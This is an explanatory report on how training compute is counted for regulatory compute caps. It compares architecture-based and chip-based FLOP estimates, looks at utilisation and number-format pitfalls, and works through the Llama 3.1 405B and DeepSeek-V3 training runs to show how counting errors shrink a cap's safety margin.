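# Measurement error in counting training compute, and how much safety margin it adds to a compute cap

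## What a training-compute cap counts, and why the count can be wrong

A compute cap limits the amount of arithmetic that a developer may use to train one AI model. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the whole training process, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip. It performs up to 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. One such chip would need about a century to reach 10^24 FLOP, a total that many recent language models exceed.

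Governments already attach duties to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, whose strictest rules for general-purpose models begin above 10^25 FLOP, and a United States order that required reports above 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it. Neither forbids a training run, but several proposals for an international treaty would. Of the eight such proposals compared in the survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four set a level of training compute that no one may exceed, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The proposals have broadly the same aim, so this thousandfold spread suggests how little anyone knows about where danger begins.

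### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators want to limit what a model can do, and they use the FLOP count as a substitute for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say they would rather limit capability. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Developers can calculate training compute from the training plan, and they have every reason to do so before spending millions of dollars on chips. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check it, since a cloud company can see how many of its chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design.

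The evidence that compute tracks capability goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models over a wide range of sizes. They measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. With model size and data in the best proportion, the loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11 per cent and each doubling by about 3 per cent. Although a miscount by a factor of two corresponds to only a small change in loss, it may still matter, because capability does not follow loss smoothly. Heim and Koessler note that gradual improvements in loss can bring jumps in particular skills, or at least apparent jumps, and that the link between skills and actual risk is weaker still. They call training compute "only a very crude proxy for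 risk" and would use it as a first filter, followed by tests of the finished model.

The proxy has also become weaker, in two ways that a perfect count would not fix. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text) took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now get a growing share of their gains from later phases, such as training a model to reason, and from text that other models generate. Ansari adds that a developer can raise performance after training by letting the model make many attempts at each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

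Since the danger point is unknown, drafters set a cap well below the compute at which they think danger begins. The gap between the two is the safety margin. Scher and colleagues justify their low limit as caution, because the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. The margin has to allow for ignorance about the danger point, for progress in training methods, which lets developers get more capability out of the same compute each year, and for errors in the count. Suppose that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^25. If a developer reports a run just under the cap, but the count is too low by a factor of two, the run has used nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The tenfold margin has shrunk to about fivefold, even though the reported count complies with the cap.

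### Counting from the model

There are two ways to count training compute. The architecture-based count starts from the model's design. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step. The developer splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the computer makes two passes through the model for each token.

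In the forward pass the computer turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one incoming value and the computer adds the product to a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass the computer works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. Each layer of the model needs two calculations here: how the prediction error depends on that layer's own parameters, and how it depends on the values that came in from the layer below, so that the same procedure can continue downwards. Each costs about as much as the forward pass through the layer, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and over a whole training run:

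C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where C is the training compute in FLOP. An invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any given token. If the invented model stored a trillion parameters but used 100 billion per token, the count would stay at 6 × 10^24. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give a count ten times too high.

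The 2 in the forward pass is a counting convention. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, and some software tools count that as one FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, because chip makers do so when they state the speed of their products. An analyst who mixes the conventions is off by a factor of two even if there is no other uncertainty. The ratio of backward to forward compute also varies. Epoch AI gives values from 1 to 3, depending on the layer and the batch size (the number of examples processed between parameter updates), though the ratio stays near 2 for most layers of a large model trained with large batches.

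A more serious omission is attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' accounting for a standard design, the ratio of omitted to counted compute is the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model carries for each token). For a model of width 10,000, the omitted compute is about 7 per cent of the counted compute with training passages of 8,000 tokens, and slightly more than 100 per cent with passages of 128,000 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, can also bias the estimates for small models. The rule works well for a large model that trains mostly on passages of moderate length, provided that the two inputs are right.

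### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based count ignores the design of the model and starts from the machines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give it as

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips and L is the length of the training run in seconds. H is the maker's stated peak speed for one chip, in FLOP/s. U is the utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieves in useful model operations. With L converted to hours, N × L gives the chip-hours, the quantity that cloud companies bill for. A 35-day run on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, again uses about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at a utilisation of 40 per cent.

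Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to know from outside. No large run comes near 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, or for earlier steps of the calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. For the 5,000 chips above, that gives 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so even an outsider who knew the chips and dates exactly would have a threefold range of estimates.

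A developer can do better by measuring utilisation, but the standard measure relies on the architecture-based rule. It uses that rule to convert the number of tokens the cluster processes per second to FLOP, then divides by the cluster's peak speed. When the developer multiplies this utilisation figure by the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based count. Agreement between the two counts is therefore evidence only when the utilisation figure is measured without that rule.

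A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits store each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16 and its variant BF16, 8 in FP8, and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. A chip's arithmetic circuits and memory channels handle a roughly fixed number of bits per second, so halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and about 1,980 trillion in FP8. A hardware-based count must therefore use the peak speed for the format the run used. An outsider who assumes FP16 for a run in FP8 will report half the true figure, if the other inputs are right. The architecture-based count does not depend on the format, because it counts a multiplication as one operation however long the numbers are.

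The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from an association of leading AI companies, calls the architecture-based formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based count for regulation because it is simple, works with unusual training methods and does not force developers to reveal their designs. They compared the two methods on 23 models and report that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68). They also stress that neither method gives the true amount, and suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

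### Three things that people call error

Some of the gap between a reported figure and the truth comes from uncertainty in the estimate, when everyone agrees on what to count but an input is missing or rough, as with the outsider's guess at utilisation. Such errors can be random, too high for one run and too low for the next, or biased, always in the same direction. Omitting attention is a bias, since it can only lower the count. For chips that run work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format. This also introduces a bias, but they recommend it as the cautious choice because it tends to overstate the total. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not bias.

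Even if a developer knows every input exactly, people can disagree over what to count. To save memory, developers often have the computer discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out those repeated operations because it says they add nothing to the model's capability. It would also leave out experiments that a developer abandons, as would Erben and colleagues. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, whereas Erben and colleagues include later phases that change the parameters of the final model. Suppose that a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum would treat models that a developer joins and then trains further as one model "with all the resulting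 computation", which seems to mean at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

The last source of error is false reporting, in which a developer or government knows the right figure but reports a lower one or hides the run altogether. The remedies are inspection, whistleblower protection and surveillance of large computing centres; a more accurate formula does little to help. Uncertainty and disagreement over scope would remain even if every developer were honest. But a generous allowance for honest error also makes cheating easier to hide.

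All these errors are easiest to handle as factors expressed in logarithms. Both formulas are products, so a mistake in one input multiplies the whole result, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. In base 10, a factor of two is 0.30, a factor of three is 0.48 and a factor of ten is 1, or one order of magnitude. If an analyst assumes a utilisation of 60 per cent when the true figure was 30, the count is too high by 0.30, a factor of two. If the analyst also uses the FP16 speed for a run in FP8, that lowers the count by 0.30 and the two errors cancel. If both errors had raised the count, it would have been too high by 0.60, a factor of four.

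On a logarithmic scale, errors by the same factor are also the same size in either direction. A count within a factor of two of 10^25 FLOP lies between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Those limits are 50% below and 100% above 10^25, but both are 0.30 orders of magnitude away from it. Safety margins can be measured on the same scale. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and danger begins at 10^26, the margin is 1 order of magnitude. A count that is too low by a factor of two uses up 0.30 of that margin, and one that is too low by a factor of three uses up nearly half.

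## Llama 3.1 405B: one training run counted two ways

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to count a large training run's compute by both methods. Meta came close with the language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024 with a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024). The model is dense, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. Meta chose this design over a mixture-of-experts because it makes training more stable. It also makes the training compute easier to count than that of a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3, where the analyst must first establish how many parameters are active.

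### The count from the model

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta states the same figure. It was the team's compute budget, and the team chose the size of the model to suit it.

The rule leaves out attention. When Erben and colleagues include it, their count rises to 4.06 × 10^25, a difference they put at about 6 per cent. For most of the run Meta used passages of 8,192 tokens, and the model's width is 16,384, so the ratio from the previous section (passage length divided by twelve times the width) is about 4 per cent. Towards the end Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens, a twentieth of the total, while lengthening the passages in stages to 131,072 tokens, where the ratio reaches 67 per cent. If all of those tokens came in full-length passages, attention adds about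 7 per cent to the whole run, and nearly half of that comes from this final phase.

Engineers count attention differently. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) follows the convention of TorchTitan, a software library for training large models, which adds 12 × layers × width × passage length for each token. This counts every token as if the model related it to the whole passage, although a language model relates a token only to the ones before it, on average half the passage. For Llama, this convention would double the addition to about 15 per cent and bring the total to nearly 4.4 × 10^25. The addition is proportionally larger for narrower models, reaching 29 per cent for the paper's 8-billion-parameter model at passages of 8,192 tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at only about 2 per cent of its total, because its model relates tokens only to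 others in the same document, even when several documents share a passage.

The number of tokens is also uncertain. In one passage, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the 15.6 trillion tokens as the ordinary stage of training, followed by the long passages, whereas Erben and colleagues count the long passages as about 5 per cent of the 15.6 trillion. If those 800 billion tokens are additional, the count rises by another 5 per cent. The later training that taught the model to follow instructions adds little. Erben and colleagues make what they call an educated guess of 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for its main component, about 1 per cent of the total. Choosing the higher figure in every case would raise the total by only about a fifth, or less than 0.1 orders of magnitude.

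### The count from the chips

Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers train on). It reports 430 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip with 8,192 chips, 400 trillion with 16,384 chips, and 380 trillion when training on the long passages. Meta gives its utilisation as 43, 41 and 38 per cent of the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

At 400 trillion FLOP/s, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 chips. The calendar time was longer because the run often stopped. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. At exactly 90 per cent, Meta would have occupied the chips for about 29 million chip-hours. An auditor who divided 3.8 × 10^25 by that number of hours and by the peak speed would find a utilisation of 36 per cent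 instead of 40. One who multiplied all the occupied hours by the peak speed and by 40 per cent would overstate the compute by 11 per cent, because the 40 per cent figure covers only the time spent on useful training.

Meta's utilisation figure rests on the architecture-based rule, so it cannot serve as an independent check on the first count. An outsider usually has to take utilisation from a typical range. With 29 million chip-hours, the 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues consider usual gives 2.1 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, has a narrower range of 30 to 50 per cent, which gives 3.1 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25. Both ranges contain the right answer. An analyst who picked a value near the middle of Epoch AI's range would be wrong by a factor of 1.3 at most if the run was typical. Even so, Epoch AI counts operations from the model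 whenever it has enough information, because a guess at utilisation can make the estimate less accurate.

### Why chips run below their peak speed

Part of the shortfall would remain even with perfect software. The H100's stated peak assumes that the circuits for matrix multiplication run at their maximum clock speed of 1,830 MHz. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), the Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but multiply large matrices. Power and heat controls held the clock between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz, with a mean of 1,352, so the chip could average at most 74 per cent of its peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on filtered text, reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s. That is 56 per cent of the stated peak, but 70 per cent of the fastest matrix multiplication listed as achievable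 in an engineering handbook.

Memory speed is a second limit. According to Epoch AI, it has not kept up with processing speed, so a newer chip may spend a larger share of its time waiting for memory.

Training a large model also takes time for communication between chips. Llama's parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips. At full scale, it trained 128 copies in parallel. Within a copy, the chips formed a pipeline of 16 stages, each of which needed the results of the one before. The last stage also had to calculate the model's output and its error, which held up the others, so Meta moved some of the model's layers to other stages to even out the work. Between copies, the chips had to exchange their changes to the parameters. When Meta went from 64 copies to 128 and kept the total batch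 the same, each copy had less to do between exchanges, and utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent. A single slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Meta also noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

The run also lost compute to restarts. It stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and only 47 of those stops were planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the rest. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama's utilisation by only about 1 per cent. The loss was larger in the Beam run, where utilisation was 21 per cent during steady training but averaged 18 per cent because the system was slow to regain full speed after each restart.

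These causes vary so much from run to run that the typical ranges are unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Average utilisation was 25 per cent, and only 14 per cent for the nine largest jobs, which used 5,888 chips each. In another case at Nvidia, someone had left a debugging option on in a 256-chip job, and the chips spent most of each step waiting for needless checks. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. An outsider could not have inferred this problem from the number of chips or the dates.

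A utilisation figure from older chips can't safely be applied to new ones. The Beam run used Nvidia's B300, for which its developers assume a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, 2.3 times that of the H100. At 21 per cent utilisation, each chip delivered about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s, only 18 per cent more than Llama's chips at full scale. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design, but an outsider who assumed 40 per cent for Beam, based on Llama, would have overstated its compute by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose slightly over time, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but it had figures for only 22 models.

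### Three figures called utilisation

The "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display is usually the share of time during which the chip was running any program, however little arithmetic the program did. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure may stay high while useful arithmetic falls, if the chip is waiting for its memory. A chip can show nearly 100 per cent while doing less than half of the useful arithmetic that its peak speed allows. Using 100 per cent instead of 41 in the hardware formula for Llama would give about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 2.4.

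Counters built into the chip come much closer. They record the share of time that the matrix circuits are active. Multiplying that share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives what Pedersen and colleagues call overall FLOP utilisation, which covers every operation that the matrix circuits execute. Some of these operations do nothing for the model. For example, the chip splits matrices into fixed-size tiles and fills incomplete ones with zeros, which adds 2 to 3 per cent on average for large matrices with well-chosen dimensions.

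Recomputing discarded intermediate results makes a bigger difference. Full recomputation adds a second forward pass to each training step, which raises the work from three units to four. Pedersen and colleagues saw this in a 256-chip run that trained an image and video generation model. The training software reported 26 per cent and the chip counters 34 per cent. Once the engineers added the repeated forward pass to the software's formula, it gave 33 per cent.

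The hardware formula needs model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only useful operations and which Meta reports. The choice between useful and executed operations matters little for Llama, because Meta trained on passages of 8,192 tokens without recomputation. With full recomputation, the same model and tokens would have required about 5.1 × 10^25 executed operations, a third more than the useful count. An inspector with only the chip counters could not tell those extra operations from a longer training run, and would have to ask whether the developer used recomputation.

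### How closely the two counts agree

The factor of 1.4 (± 0.68) that Erben and colleagues found between the two methods comes from 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both counts. The two sets of estimates fit a common line with an R² of 0.897, so one accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the other. However, a high R² is easy to reach when models differ greatly in size, and the two methods can still disagree widely about single models.

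Erben and colleagues also write, citing Epoch AI, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when the analyst has to guess some of the inputs. Their own comparison contradicts this. If all 23 ratios of the larger estimate to the smaller lay between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, their standard deviation could not be more than about 0.5. It was 0.68, so the two counts for at least one model differed by more than a factor of two, though that figure still describes most well-documented runs.

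One proposed remedy is for regulators to take the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each. Averaging helps only when the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they are not if the developer derived utilisation from the architecture-based rule.

A cooperative developer with complete logs doesn't have to guess at utilisation and knows the exact number of parameters and tokens, but the software that converts those counts into FLOP can still be wrong. Epoch AI warns that such programs can overcount or undercount, and that some leave out certain operations. At Nvidia, the reported utilisation for a 288-chip job training a sparse model was 54 per cent, apparently one of the best on its clusters, while the chip counters showed 26 per cent. The software had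 used a figure of 2,048 values per token for parts of the model where the designers had compressed them to 512. The corrected utilisation was 18 per cent, so the software had overcounted the compute about threefold. Pedersen and colleagues traced the largest disagreements to formulas that engineers had written for other designs.

The counters can catch such mistakes because they do not depend on the model's design. In the Nvidia jobs that used 768 chips or more, the counters and the software differed by an average of 2 to 12 per cent of the utilisation figure, depending on the size of the job. On a run with 6,144 newer chips, which the engineers followed for 711 hours, the two agreed on average to within one percentage point. But this check requires the developer to keep the records, and when Nvidia reviewed its own clusters, only about a fifth of the workloads reported useful utilisation.

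For a dense model like Llama, most of the remaining error comes from conventions that a cap could fix in advance: the rate for attention, whether recomputation counts, and which stages of training belong to the run. If a treaty settled those points and the developer checked its software against the chip counters, the count could be accurate to within about 10%, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. That would use up very little of a tenfold safety margin.

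## DeepSeek-V3: counting operations in a sparse model

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on almost as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B but with about a tenth of the compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly everything an outsider needs to count that compute from either the model or the chips. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in FP16 and FP8. Even with these figures, using total instead of active parameters makes the count from the model 18 times too high, and using the wrong peak speed can make the count from the chips several times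 too high.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model is a stack of layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. In each layer, attention comes first, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A dense model has one such network per layer and sends every token through it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces it with many smaller networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 257 experts in each of its last 58 layers. One of them processes every token, and each of the other 256 processes only some of the tokens.

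When a token reaches one of these layers, the model scores how well the token matches each of the 256 experts. It runs the token through the eight highest-scoring experts and the shared expert. It then adds up their outputs, weighting the eight by their scores, and passes the sum to the next layer. The other 248 experts require no computation for that token in either the forward or the backward pass.

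Each token uses a fixed number of experts, so the amount of arithmetic does not depend on the text. But if many tokens go to the same expert, the software may drop some of them, and the formula then overstates the compute. DeepSeek avoided this by adjusting the selection after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely. It reports that the run dropped no tokens.

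The figure of 37 billion parameters per token follows from the dimensions in the technical report. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the 257 experts in each of 58 layers hold about 656 billion, or 98 per cent of the model. Each token uses nine experts per layer, which hold 23 billion parameters in total. It also uses the 14 billion parameters outside the experts, mostly in attention, which brings the total to 37 billion.

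### The count from the model

With the active parameters, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. This mistake would place DeepSeek-V3 above Llama 3.1 405B and at six times the EU's 10^25 threshold, when it is at a third of that threshold.

The error from counting all parameters instead of only the active ones has grown as models have become sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which Mistral released in late 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), so using the total would make its operation count 3.6 times too high. For DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, the factor is 11.

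Multiplying the total of 671 billion parameters by 8/256, the fraction of experts active for each token, gives 21 billion active parameters. This is too low by a factor of 1.8 because it treats attention as sparse too. No standard correction exists, since developers can divide the work between attention and experts as they like. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, trained small models with many different divisions. The best division shifted towards the experts as compute grew, and shifted more slowly in sparser models. An outsider therefore needs the model's full dimensions, which DeepSeek has published but most leading developers keep secret.

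Erben and colleagues advise regulators to count only operations that involve active parameters. But their guidance also has a formula for runs in which the developer freezes part of the model, so training leaves those parameters unchanged. A frozen parameter requires 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the computer skips the calculation of how to change it. The formula gives the compute per token as twice the "active" parameters plus four times the total. "Active" here has to mean parameters that training changes, and "total" has to mean all those the token passes through. Putting DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters into that formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 12 times too high. A treaty would need separate terms for the parameters a token passes through and the parameters that training changes.

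### What the simple rule leaves out

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple count of 6 × 37 billion. At that rate, the whole pre-training run comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 per cent more than the simple count.

Attention probably explains the difference. By the dimensions in the technical report, DeepSeek-V3's attention adds about 31 billion FLOP, or 14 per cent. A standard design with the same width of 7,168 and passages of 4,096 tokens would add only about 5 per cent, but DeepSeek's attention works with far more values per token than the model's width. Including attention would bring the total to 253 billion. The match may be partly luck, because the same paper gives 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion parameters, which is only 18 billion above the simple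 rule and too little to cover attention.

A smaller addition, roughly 4 per cent, comes from an extra layer that DeepSeek-V3 used during training to predict the token after the next one. DeepSeek can discard this layer when the model is in use, but its operations belong in the count because they help to train the rest of the model.

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model on longer passages in two short phases, one with passages of 32,000 tokens and one with 128,000. These phases used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pre-training total, but took 119,000 chip-hours, or 4.5 per cent of the pre-training chip-hours. The simple rule gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for these phases, but including attention raises the count to about 10^23, nearly four times as much. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3 because the phases were so short, but a developer who trained mostly on long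 passages could report a quarter of the true compute by applying the simple rule.

Counting everything gives about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is 1.2 times the simple count, or 0.08 orders of magnitude higher. This is within the spread that specialists already accept for the rule. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of emissions from training, reports that the factor of 6 can range from 5 to 8 for language models. The factor for DeepSeek-V3 is 6.8, using DeepSeek's own figure per token.

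An outsider could have come close to DeepSeek-V3's training compute without knowing the number of training tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP using a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for all 671 billion parameters. Applying the rule to only the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens and a compute count 20 times too low. The rule comes from work on dense models, and one close estimate does not show which parameter count to use for the next sparse model.

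### The count from the chips

The 2.664 million chip-hours are 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the H800's FP16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the cluster could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent utilisation typical, which gives an estimate of 2.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The count from the model falls within this range.

But DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. The technical report lists the exceptions, which include the attention operators and the model's final output step. Judging by the model's dimensions, about 85 per cent of the operations ran in FP8, for which the chip's peak speed is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s. At 30 to 50 per cent of that peak, the same chip-hours give 5.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole range is too high, by a factor of 1.7 at the bottom and 2.9 at the top.

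The analyst who wrongly used the FP16 peak therefore gets the right answer, while the one who read the technical report more carefully and used the FP8 peak overestimates the compute. The count from the model implies a utilisation of 35 per cent against the FP16 peak, which is within the typical range, but only 17 per cent against the FP8 peak, which is far below it. Weighting the two peaks by the mix of formats gives a peak of about 1,700 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of about 20 per cent. The next section discusses whether an FP8 operation should count for as much as an FP16 one under a cap.

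Erben and colleagues cautiously advise using the peak speed of the shortest number format. For DeepSeek-V3, this would overstate training compute two- or threefold unless the regulator also had a utilisation figure measured against that peak. A utilisation percentage is useless without the peak speed it refers to. The useful speed per chip avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a peak speed. DeepSeek's run averaged 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip by the simple count, regardless of number format.

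The chip-hour count has little room for error. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the full cluster, which gives 54 days for all of pre-training. No training failure forced it to go back to an earlier copy of the model. The chip-hour count excludes earlier research and test runs.

### Why utilisation figures from dense models do not carry over

Each of Llama's chips delivered 400 trillion useful FLOP/s in BF16. Each of DeepSeek's delivered 343 trillion, even though it did most of its work in a format that is twice as fast. Much of the difference comes from traffic between experts, which a dense model doesn't have. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight machines, so in every layer each token has to travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results have to travel back.

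The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives a ratio of computation to communication of about one to one. DeepSeek avoided most of the resulting delay by having the chips compute on one group of tokens while another was in transit. It also sent each token to no more than four machines, because the links between machines are about three times slower than those inside them. It still had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or 15 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, for moving data. Chips are also most efficient on large matrices, and sparse models split the work into smaller ones because an average expert processes only one token in 32.

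*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Nvidia's engineers trained the DeepSeek-V3 design on 1,024 H100s in FP8 and reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 19 per cent of the FP8 peak. DeepSeek's result was therefore not peculiar to its own software or to the H800's slower links.

Dense and sparse models have both been tested in FP8 on the GB200, a newer Nvidia system. Nvidia's *Performance Summary* lists 1,957 trillion FLOP/s per chip for the dense Llama 3 70B, and Nvidia elsewhere gives up to 1,960 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1,048 trillion in the Megatron Core tests, 54 per cent of the dense speed. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the 70B test used only 64 chips and passages twice as long. But an outsider who used the dense speed to estimate the compute of a sparse run on these chips would overstate it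 by a factor of about 1.9.

Speeds also vary more among sparse models, because they depend so much on how well the software handles the traffic. Nvidia cites 606 trillion FLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek-V3 in earlier GB200 results, compared with the 1,048 trillion above. On the GB300, the next version, Nvidia reports 1,648 trillion, while the Megatron Core tests reached 1,233 trillion. An inspector with the right model and chip could still be off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 if the reference figure came from a different software version or set-up.

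More reference figures for training speed are becoming available. DeepSeek-V3 is now the largest sparse model in the industry benchmark MLPerf Training, and Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports a run on 8,192 GB200 chips. But companies tune such runs to set records, so their speeds are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary developer achieves.

### Zeros inside the matrices

Mixture-of-experts is a coarse kind of sparsity, since it leaves whole networks unused. Nvidia's chips also support a fine-grained kind, in which the developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, so it multiplies matrices twice as fast.

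Nvidia advertises this doubled speed. Its H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for FP8, with a note that these are speeds "with sparsity". The chip performs only half of those operations and skips the other half. The ordinary, dense speeds are 989 and 1,979 trillion. An analyst who finds 1,979 trillion in a table without the note therefore cannot tell whether it is the 16-bit speed with sparsity or the FP8 speed without it.

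DeepSeek's technical report describes no fine-grained sparsity, so the dense speeds apply to its run. An analyst who used the sparse speed of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would get 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put DeepSeek-V3 above the EU threshold when the true figure is around 3.3 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24. This error can only raise the estimate, so a developer would have good reason to point it out, and the analyst can easily correct it by checking the datasheet's footnotes.

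For a run that does use fine-grained sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only the model's non-zero parameters. For the count from the chips, they say to substitute the corresponding peak speed. If that means the speed with sparsity, the two methods will disagree by a factor of two, because that speed includes the skipped multiplications and the count from the model does not. The dense speed matches the count from the model.

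### Models merged from several trained parts

Developers can also build a model out of others they have already trained. Erben and colleagues distinguish several cases to decide how much of the earlier compute counts toward the new model. Averaging copies of a model saved at different points in one run adds nothing, because the run's compute already includes all of them. If the developer averages models that started from a common base and then trained on different data, the base counts once and each model's additional training counts in full.

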